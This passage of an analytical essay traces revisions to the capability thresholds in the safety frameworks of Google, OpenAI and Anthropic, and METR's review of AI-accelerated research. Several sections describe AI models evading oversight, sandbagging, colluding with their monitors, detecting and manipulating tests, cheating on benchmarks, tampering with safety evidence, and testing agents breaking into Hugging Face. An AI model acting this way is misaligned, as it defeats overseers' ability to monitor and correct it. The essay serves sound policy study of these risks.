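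Persuasion fits that definition poorly. If a model helped someone swing an election with false stories, the harm might be serious without killing thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Persuasion also tends to work slowly. It could still meet the last criterion, though, because that covers harm that is either immediate or irremediable, and an election is hard to undo. OpenAI did not assess persuasion against each criterion. It did more of this for AI self-improvement, which it called plausible, net new and potentially irremediable.

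Five months later Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably lead to additional harm at a severe scale. According to Flynn and colleagues, the threshold puts into practice Google's research on how generative AI manipulates people and how to evaluate that manipulation.

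Google and OpenAI describe the danger of manipulation in similar terms. Google wrote that manipulation does its harm more slowly than other misuse and that society can defend itself against it. It called the research "nascent", labelled its threshold exploratory and warned that the threshold might change substantially. The two companies still reached opposite decisions about whether to list manipulation, mainly because they have different rules for what belongs on the list. OpenAI tracks a capability only if its harm would be fast or irreparable, while Google treated the slower harm as a reason for a lower level of security.

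In a footnote to its May 2025 policy, Anthropic recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. Google had a similar view of the research but included the capability without waiting for it to mature.

Legal requirements may also have influenced Google's change in September 2025, though Google did not give them as a reason. Similar requirements were part of why OpenAI included a manipulation tier in its separate compliance document of May 2026. A new kind of AI does not seem to explain either company's change to its list. OpenAI had listed persuasion in 2023, when people mostly used its models as chatbots, and neither company cited reasoning models or agents when it made its change.

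Google's choice seems better for a danger that nobody understands well, because it obliges the company to keep looking for it. But it gives Google's testers limited guidance. The framework does not specify which contexts are high-stakes, and it is hard to say when a change in someone's beliefs is substantial or how many people's beliefs must change to cause severe harm.

### Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

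Anthropic's 2.1 revision of March 2025 added a second weapons threshold. The existing one covered a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The new one covered a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme with its own expert teams, for example by designing new weapons, speeding up existing processes or greatly reducing technical barriers.

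Anthropic said it wanted to clarify which capabilities would need more than ASL-3 protections. It expected the new threshold to require ASL-4, but had not yet worked out what that level would involve. In the same revision, it promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Adding the threshold looks like upkeep, because with only the lower one, the policy would have set no further requirements for weapons capabilities once a model had passed it.

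Anthropic reworded the higher threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", and gave no further explanation in its changelog. The new, much more specific version covers models that can stand in for the scarce experts whose knowledge is now the main obstacle to developing new chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to get through the whole process, from design to deployment, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from top programmes. The weapon has to be capable of consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The model's effect is judged against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

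The new wording is broader than the 2025 wording because the team no longer has to belong to a state. But it is also narrower, because it is no longer enough for a model to speed up an existing programme, and a weapon that could kill thousands of people might not count. Some of these differences may date from the rewrite in February 2026. The new wording does improve the guidance, because evaluators can test whether a strong team with the model does as well as a strong team with a specialist, which is more definite than asking whether help was "substantial". They could not safely run the whole experiment, so they would still have to rely on parts of it.

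In February 2025, Google replaced its two biological thresholds with one. The 2024 thresholds were for a model that helps a non-expert develop known biological threats and for one that helps an expert develop new ones. The new threshold was for a model that significantly helps an attacker with few resources to cause mass casualties. Less than two months after Google dropped its threshold for experts and novel threats, Anthropic added one for state programmes, which have their own experts. In September 2025, Google extended its threshold to attackers with medium resources.

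The developers have also moved in different directions on nuclear and radiological weapons. Google named them as candidates in its first framework and added them in February 2025. OpenAI moved them to its research list two months later. Anthropic covered them in version 2.2 of its policy, which stayed in force until February 2026, but version 3 limits its weapons thresholds to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic gives no reason in the changelog, although OpenAI's point about fissile material would be a sensible one. These decisions concern the same danger in the same period, so the differences must come from the companies' judgements rather than from changes in AI.

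### Hacking

Google has defined its hacking thresholds in three ways. In 2024 it had one level for a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, and another for a model that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical infrastructure. In February 2025 Google redefined both in terms of cost. The higher level required a model to cut the resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, compared with the AI tools of 2024.

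In September 2025 Google removed both the level for automated attacks on weak targets and the factor of ten, leaving the present threshold of "sufficient uplift". Flynn and colleagues describe the revision as sharpening the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. That fairly describes which threats remain on the list. But the wording became less precise, because a tester could at least try to estimate the tenfold reduction in cost that the old wording specified.

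In 2025, Google dropped its threshold for fully automated attacks, even though agents, the kind of system most likely to carry them out, were coming into wide use. This timing is odd if technology drives revisions. Google may have dropped the threshold because these attacks do not reach the severity it now requires. It had already noted that people with limited expertise could attack weakly defended organisations without AI. An agent that attacked thousands of small organisations at once could still cause severe harm, and Google's staff would have to recognise this under the general wording.

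Anthropic's 2025 policy had no full threshold for hacking. Anthropic kept "cyber operations" on a watch list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and promised to keep assessing it. It thought a threshold might be unnecessary because defenders could use the same abilities. The July 2026 version dropped the watch list and has no entry for hacking in its table of thresholds. Anthropic can still examine hacking in its risk reports, since the table sets only the minimum they must cover. But a month later, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of hacking ability, which OpenAI considered a possible reason to halt development and Anthropic's table did not include.

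### Misaligned models

Google's first framework did not cover misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend, but named them as a subject for future work. In version 2.0, Google added two levels for "deceptive alignment", its term for the risk that an AI system purposefully undermines human control. A model reaches the first level when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it would seriously undermine human control without extra safeguards. It reaches the second when Google still cannot rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

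For the first level, Google proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. Google had no safeguard for the second level and promised research. It already planned to cover misalignment in May 2024, before the first reasoning models, so the shift to those models did not cause the addition. The shift probably influenced the addition, though, because such a monitor is far more useful when models write out long chains of reasoning.

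Google DeepMind (2025) announced this as an "industry leading approach". Seven months later, in version 3.0, it kept both levels but called the section "illustrative only" because the approach was so new. It gave no rule for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. It also became less confident about monitoring, changing its description from "an effective mitigation" in February to "one possible mitigation".

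In the same version, Google started to address misalignment through its thresholds for machine-learning research. Flynn and colleagues explain that a model able to speed up AI research might act in ways nobody directed and would probably be used in developing and deploying AI. Google therefore extended its safety reviews to large-scale use of such models inside the company. Version 3.1 completed this move by merging the two areas. This change is the clearest case of a revision that followed from a change in how people use AI, because the danger depends on developers using models to help build other models.

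Google kept the old first level almost word for word in the merger, as a Tracked Capability Level for "stealth and situational awareness". It now has to assess a model at this level periodically, and to find the remaining risk acceptable before an external release or a high-risk use inside the company, such as automating machine-learning research. But the level now ranks lower, because it represents significant harm, and Google reserves the severe category for models that can accelerate or automate AI research. Google dropped the old second level, so no threshold now marks the point at which a model can get past the monitor, although Google's assessments may take account of how well its defences work.

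OpenAI's research list of April 2025 has two related entries. One is sandbagging, where a model performs differently on safety tests than it would in real use, for example by hiding what it can do. The other is undermining safeguards, which a model might do by colluding with the model that is supposed to oversee it or by planting flaws in safety code. OpenAI did not say that technology had prompted these additions, but it wrote in the same document that its systems were becoming "increasingly agentic", and neither behaviour would matter much in a model that could not plan.

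Anthropic's May 2025 policy mentioned models that subvert their operators' goals only in its background section, as an example of a future risk. However, it already required an argument about misaligned goals once a model could automate entry-level AI research. Version 3 of the policy gave the danger its own threshold, which a system reaches when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity to pursue goals and conceal what it is doing. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety.

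Anthropic calls the entries in its new table "capability or usage" thresholds, and this one depends on both. A model with modest abilities might reach it at a company that lets it write and approve most of the code, but would not at one that uses it only to answer questions. A developer could also cross the threshold by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one. Tests of the model alone would not reveal this, so the developer also has to track what its staff allow the model to do.

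## One threshold followed through its revisions: AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research more often than any other on its list. It added the threshold in October 2024, split it in March 2025, and revised it in February, April and July 2026. The worry throughout has been that if models do much of the work of building their successors, each generation may arrive sooner and do more of the work on the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. Capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can test or secure them.

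### The wordings from 2024 to April 2026

The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two reasons for adding the threshold. Rapid advances in AI could outpace the company's ability to evaluate new risks, and a model that significantly advances AI research might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. The threshold covered two abilities, fully automating entry-level AI research and dramatically accelerating "effective scaling", which is the combined growth in training compute and the efficiency of its use.

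In March 2025 Anthropic gave each ability its own threshold, for the same reason it added a second weapons threshold in that revision. The split made sense because a model that can do a junior researcher's job is less alarming than one that speeds up the whole field, and separate thresholds let Anthropic set different safeguards for them.

In February 2026 Anthropic shifted its focus to research in "key domains", with AI research as an early proxy for the rest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, describes these as domains where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. The company tests only AI research for now, partly because it is easier to assess and partly because faster AI research could quickly bring on the other threats. The change tied the threshold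 more closely to the harm Anthropic feared but didn't make it easier to measure whether a model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's risk report of the same month shows the difficulty. Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of its tests for autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey's most important question, which was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

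Five employees at first gave a less sceptical answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the model's months of public use.

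METR also objected to the argument itself, saying that ruling out full automation was not enough. If AI ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analysed the results while people chose the research direction, progress might still speed up enormously.

The April wording addresses this objection by treating acceleration alone as enough to meet the threshold. METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements eight days before the new version took effect, but Anthropic attributes the change only to "further discussion" of how to apply the threshold. It describes the April revision as mostly clarification, with some substantive changes to match its original intent.

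### The test since July 2026

The threshold can now be met in two ways, through replacement or through acceleration.

The replacement test is met if Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. This requires far more capability than replacing one entry-level researcher. The April and July texts have no threshold for that lower ability, although Anthropic notes in both that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

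The acceleration test has four conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- This rate is also double the fastest that Anthropic has observed without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the doubling comes substantially from automating research or engineering, and not from more staff, more compute or general gains in productivity.
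- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic defines double the rate as two years of ordinary progress in one year. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year. These gains multiply, so the effective scale of training grows 9-fold (3 × 3) in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two. A company moving at double the rate would achieve about 81-fold growth in a single year, not 18-fold (2 × 9).

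If compute still grew by only 3× in the year, AI in this example would have to triple the pace of algorithmic research to double the overall pace of progress. Algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, because 3 × 27 = 81, and a gain that large ordinarily takes three years (3 × 3 × 3). Anthropic warns for a similar reason that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress.

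### The case that the July revision excludes

The April wording lacked the second condition. It compared actual progress only with the progress Anthropic would expect without AI's help. It also required only that the trend "could" lead to more acceleration, whereas the July wording uses "seems likely to".

Anthropic made these changes after discussing what would happen if AI helped researchers a great deal while overall progress stayed level or slowed. In its example, compute stops growing, leaving only the 3× progress that comes from better algorithms. AI then helps the company's researchers improve the algorithms by 9×. This is double the rate they would have managed alone, since 3 × 3 = 9, but no faster than an ordinary year. The April wording could have counted this as dramatic acceleration. Under the July wording, progress would also have to reach 81×.

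Anthropic argues for the exclusion on the grounds that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If a slowdown elsewhere keeps cancelling out the help from AI, there may be good reason to expect steady progress. This is a sensible answer to the danger named in 2024, that progress would outrun safety work, because if progress is steady, a safety team has about as long to test each new generation as it had before, however much of the research AI has done.

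But the slowdown may not last. If compute in the example started growing by 3× a year again, progress would jump from 9× to 27× a year without any improvement in the models' ability to do research. That would still be below the threshold, but the company would have less time to prepare for further advances.

The July wording also misses a danger that depends on how much of the research AI does rather than how fast the research goes. Anthropic warns in the same part of its policy that AI systems might by then do much of the analysis behind a developer's risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. That could happen even if progress did not accelerate. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings partly covers this danger, but it leads to less demanding safeguards. The July exclusion therefore works well for the danger of runaway progress but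 rather badly for the danger of depending on AI researchers.

The revision probably didn't decide the outcome of Anthropic's next risk report, though the timing might look suspicious. Anthropic made the revision on 8 July, and the report covered what METR calls the "July 15th models". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the report, published in August, that AI was making its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. On that estimate, its models would not have met the April test either.

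### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR then examined how fast Anthropic was progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The researchers had data on training compute, headcount, AI use inside the company and test scores for unreleased models. Three of those models had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

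The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate that the pace has doubled also draws on other evidence and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

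The estimate depends on the data and the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warnings that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The second warning matters for the July test because Anthropic has to compare current progress with its fastest earlier period.

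METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but cannot explain why it has lasted so long. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Most of AI's contribution comes from assisting researchers rather than working on its own.

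That guess allows a rough check against the test. If progress has gone from 1 to 1.9 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would now be about 1.2. The actual rate would be about 1.6 times that, short of double. At the top of the confidence interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives slightly more than double. The calculation is crude because the 80% is very uncertain and the causes may not simply add up, but it suggests that the observed figures alone aren't enough to determine whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

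In informal polls, employees reported a much larger effect, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is not the same as the company's pace.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that Chan and Huamani reproduce. He argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

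The public also can't see the acceleration clearly in released models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at those models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. That argument fails once unreleased models are included. So a threshold based on the pace of progress needs either an honest developer or an outsider with access to the developer's internal data.

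### The determination of November 2026

On the same day as its main assessment, METR published a review of the August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold at the time. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further: Mowshowitz quotes her as writing that, from her reading of the main assessment and Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

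By then, Anthropic had started to change its position. In a stock-market filing of 2 November, it wrote that it might soon reach the threshold, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. This assessment was about future models, and Anthropic had not identified any current model as past the threshold. Eight days later, in the filing that Zinner quotes, it declared the threshold met, again because of what it expected from future models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, which reports its tests of that model, Anthropic does not count the model as past the threshold.

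These statements are consistent, because the acceleration test covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes. The word "expect" is probably the most useful one in the test, because it takes several models to establish a doubling by measurement, and by then the acceleration is well under way. Anthropic's estimates show this lag. Its system card for Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7, while METR reached 1.9 by adding newer internal models. In the filing of 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might not recognise a future one in time.

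By the tests of durability, this threshold has done very well on reach but was weak on guidance. The danger that Anthropic described in October 2024, advances that outpace its ability to deal with the risks, is almost the same as the one it described to investors two years later. But Anthropic's changelog concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and each wording left something important for staff to judge: how much acceleration was dramatic, what progress would have been without AI, or what the next models would do. The April and July texts give reviewers a definite claim to dispute, whereas "significantly advance AI development" gave them very little. Even with the more exact wording, METR and Anthropic could disagree about whether the same July models might have crossed the threshold.

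Anthropic also has a financial interest in the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's original October filing as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement, with a warning that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. Investors may welcome news that AI is speeding up the company's research, but formally finding that a model has crossed the threshold can bring extra duties. These conflicting incentives make outside review more important for this threshold than for most others.

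### What follows from crossing the line

For models at this level, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers. It will log all critical activity in AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than its bug bounty participants do. Its non-binding recommendations for the whole industry go further and include controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing the company's models.

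Few duties apply automatically. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that it concludes has crossed this threshold, and the public version leaves out important information. Because the conclusion must be about a particular model, a declaration about expected progress doesn't clearly trigger this duty. The review would have been compulsory in August if Anthropic had judged that its models had crossed the threshold and the redactions had been significant. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review, but it had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of its wider work at the company.

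Anthropic has also promised to delay development in two situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can already make that argument, it will wait until its own safety measures match theirs. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies have similar capabilities and some have weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

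The delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next training run may therefore go beyond what the policy requires. On 5 November McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the pace of progress inside Anthropic, how the company stood against its policy, and new safety measures. In the filing of 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering revising the policy again to keep people in control of that work.

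## When tests and safeguards go out of date before the threshold does

Anthropic kept rewording its threshold for automated research because it struggled to define what it was looking for. OpenAI had less trouble defining dangerous hacking. In September 2026 it placed a model at its Critical level for the first time, using its existing wording. But one of its tests had become too easy, and its framework did not specify the safeguards for that level. A serious accident had also happened during internal testing, when most of the framework's safeguards were not yet required.

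### The testing rules that Anthropic dropped in 2024

Anthropic found early on that tests can go out of date. Its 2023 policy set several rules for testing its models, including how much effort to put into elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Anthropic replaced four of these rules in October 2024.

| Old rule | Replacement | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests fixed in advance | An affirmative case that the model is far enough from the threshold | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests change too often for the board to approve each one |
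| Full testing every three months | Full testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements made after training | Teams tested often when they should have tested thoroughly and improved their methods |
| A sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold | Informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results | The science of evaluation could not support a precise figure |
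| 1% of compute for elicitation | As much effort as a real attacker would probably make | Specific methods can go out of date when research moves on |

Effective compute reflects only training, so it doesn't change when someone finds a better way to prompt a finished model or builds a new tool for it. The six-month limit is there to catch such improvements.

The first change was the most important because it reversed the burden of proof. A fixed test raises the alarm only if the model passes it. Under the new rule, Anthropic had to argue that a model was still well short of the threshold, and missing evidence counted against the model. This is stricter in principle but harder to verify. Someone with access to the records could have checked whether Anthropic had tested within three months or kept a sixfold buffer, but whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold depends on which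 evidence staff collect and how they interpret it, as in the survey of 16 employees that METR criticised.

Anthropic had a good reason for the longer interval, since rushed tests are not much use. But three of its internal models finished training between July and October 2026, so several models can now finish training within six months. Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed.

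### Why reasoning models and agents are hard to test

A capability evaluation should show what a model can do for someone who tries hard to get the most out of it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this aim, called full elicitation, among the usual components of a threshold policy. Full elicitation was easier in September 2023, when language models were, in Anthropic's words, "essentially chat interfaces". Testers could ask a set of questions, grade the answers and be fairly confident that a user wouldn't get much more out of the model.

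A reasoning model that fails after a minute might succeed after an hour, so a test score depends on the computing budget as well as the model. Testers can try several budgets, but not every budget a well-funded attacker might use. A budget that suited the last model may also be wrong for the next one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's new model, Astra, succeeded at hacking tasks much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while generating far less text.

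An agent's score depends on its tools and permissions as well. OpenAI tested Astra's hacking ability with the wider access it gives to selected security professionals, and the ordinary product would have done worse. Using the wider access is right for a capability evaluation, which is supposed to find the upper limit. But somebody may build better tools a month after the test, and the old score would then be too low even though the model hasn't changed.

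Tests also become too easy as models improve. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that its staff can run quickly. Passing them doesn't prove that a model could help someone make a weapon, but Anthropic can no longer use them to argue that the risk is low, a situation it calls the "zone of ambiguity". More realistic studies haven't resolved this either. The results of a large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial was finished.

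Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always be able to show its models won't sabotage its work, because AI may increasingly be able "to detect and manipulate testing". It also wants its outside reviewers to know how evaluations can mislead. Making a test longer or harder doesn't solve this, because a model can still hide an ability.

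### METR's time horizons

METR's 2026 measurements of time horizons quantify two of these difficulties. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which its success rate falls to one half. METR estimates it by testing the model on tasks of many lengths.

The method needs tasks that are hard enough for the model to fail. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer, so METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. With so few tasks in that range, a single unusual one can change the estimate considerably. Adding long tasks is slow because somebody has to design each one and establish how long it takes a person.

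Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. A model cheats when it gets the score without doing the task, such as by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. If a developer set a threshold at one 40-hour week of independent work, the same model could fall on either side of it.

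There is no obviously correct way to count runs in which a model cheated, because they don't show whether it can do the task. And for a hacking threshold, the ability to find a flaw in a scoring program is itself worrying.

Such a threshold would have been easier to apply when models were weaker, because METR's collection covers the two- to eight-hour tasks in Anthropic's 2025 checkpoint much better. So a threshold based on task length is still reasonable, but METR can't currently measure the lengths that matter most for the newest models.

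### OpenAI's hacking levels in 2026

OpenAI started to act on its uncertainty before its tests were conclusive. In December 2025 it was planning as though new models could pose a High risk, according to a brief news report (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High for cybersecurity, a rating it applied as a precaution.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra's preliminary evaluation results were strong enough that it could not rule out the model having reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical. This was the first Critical classification, and it came about seven months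 after the first High one.

A model can reach the Critical level either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included information about these flaws, so it built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unreported flaws. The replacement will have the same problem as the original once new models train on data from that summer.

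OpenAI also had experts test Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. The model found unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. This is better evidence than a benchmark score because it is close to what the threshold describes. Deciding whether the result met the threshold still required some judgement, since a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it made that judgement.

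The episode suggests that a threshold can be clear enough to recognise when a model has crossed it, even if the available tests can't show that a model is still below it. One convincing demonstration can show that a model has an ability, but testers could only show that it lacks the ability by ruling out every tool, budget and method that might bring it out.

### What a precautionary classification does

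When OpenAI says that it can't rule out a level, it applies safeguards before it knows whether the model needs them. For Astra, this brought stricter controls forward by 25 days. This slowed OpenAI's research, but otherwise a model that turned out to be Critical would have been working under weaker controls. Anthropic made the same choice when its tests could no longer show whether its models had passed a threshold, for example when it activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025.

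Precaution causes delay, and it also does little to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments, but announcing that a model might be dangerous turned out to be "a weak external case" for asking everyone else to take costly measures. A company needs much less evidence to justify its own caution than to convince a rival.

A threshold also becomes less useful as tests get worse. If a developer can't rule out the High level for any new model, it has to treat them all as High, and the threshold no longer helps it decide which ones need more protection. OpenAI's planning in December 2025 was already close to this. In effect, the High safeguards become a minimum for every new model. That is safe enough if they work, but the developer then needs a reliable test for the next level up.

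At the highest level, precaution requires safeguards that may not exist yet. OpenAI had to work out the safeguards for Astra and decide whether they were good enough within the same few weeks. It concluded that they reduced the risk enough to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking features at first.

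### From lists of safeguards to arguments for safety

When threshold policies were new, the usual advice was to decide on safeguards in advance. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends setting risk thresholds beforehand and committing to specific mitigations at each one. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels took this approach. Each level was a set of required protections, and a more capable model needed a higher level.

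Anthropic defined the first levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not know what models several generations away would need. It then moved away from the lists in stages. In October 2024 it changed the ASL-3 requirements to specify the result and leave the method open. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below, since thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In February 2026 it stopped using lists for future models. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low.

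Anthropic also doubted that a single company could provide the strongest controls. A RAND report describes security against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and says that achieving it will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. That is a fair point, although Anthropic's solution also freed it from a commitment it expected to have trouble keeping.

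If a model could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, its developer now has to argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this argument to require restrictions that are hard to get around and precautions against opportunistic theft of the model. It has also promised to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, so a list still covers the safeguards it already understands.

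A safety argument has an advantage over a list, because a safeguard can be present and still work badly. OpenAI tested how often its models refused requests for forbidden hacking help when users tried to trick them. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the time and Astra 91.5%. Both models would satisfy a list that required developers to train their models to refuse. In a safety argument, the developer would have to explain what stops the 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse.

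But outsiders can check a list more easily than an argument. An auditor can establish whether a company runs a filter on every request, whereas two competent auditors could disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that one party's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the company's own assessment is adequate. Anthropic commissions an outside compliance review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether it reached the right conclusions. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to judge the arguments of all the leading developers.

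OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on the blog ailabwatch, objected that the framework sets no level of assurance for them and concluded that this wasn't much of a commitment.

One way to make an argument easier to check is to break it into claims that could turn out to be false. OpenAI did this in November 2026, when it gave four outside organisations access to its systems. One of them, Apollo Research, is testing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine four claims:

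- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

A reader can see what evidence would count against each claim, which is clearly better than a general assurance that the risk is low. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the access includes unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour.

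The access has limits. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

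### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a model's hacking ability when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened before the model's release and without a malicious user, whereas most safeguards in OpenAI's framework were meant to prevent misuse after release.

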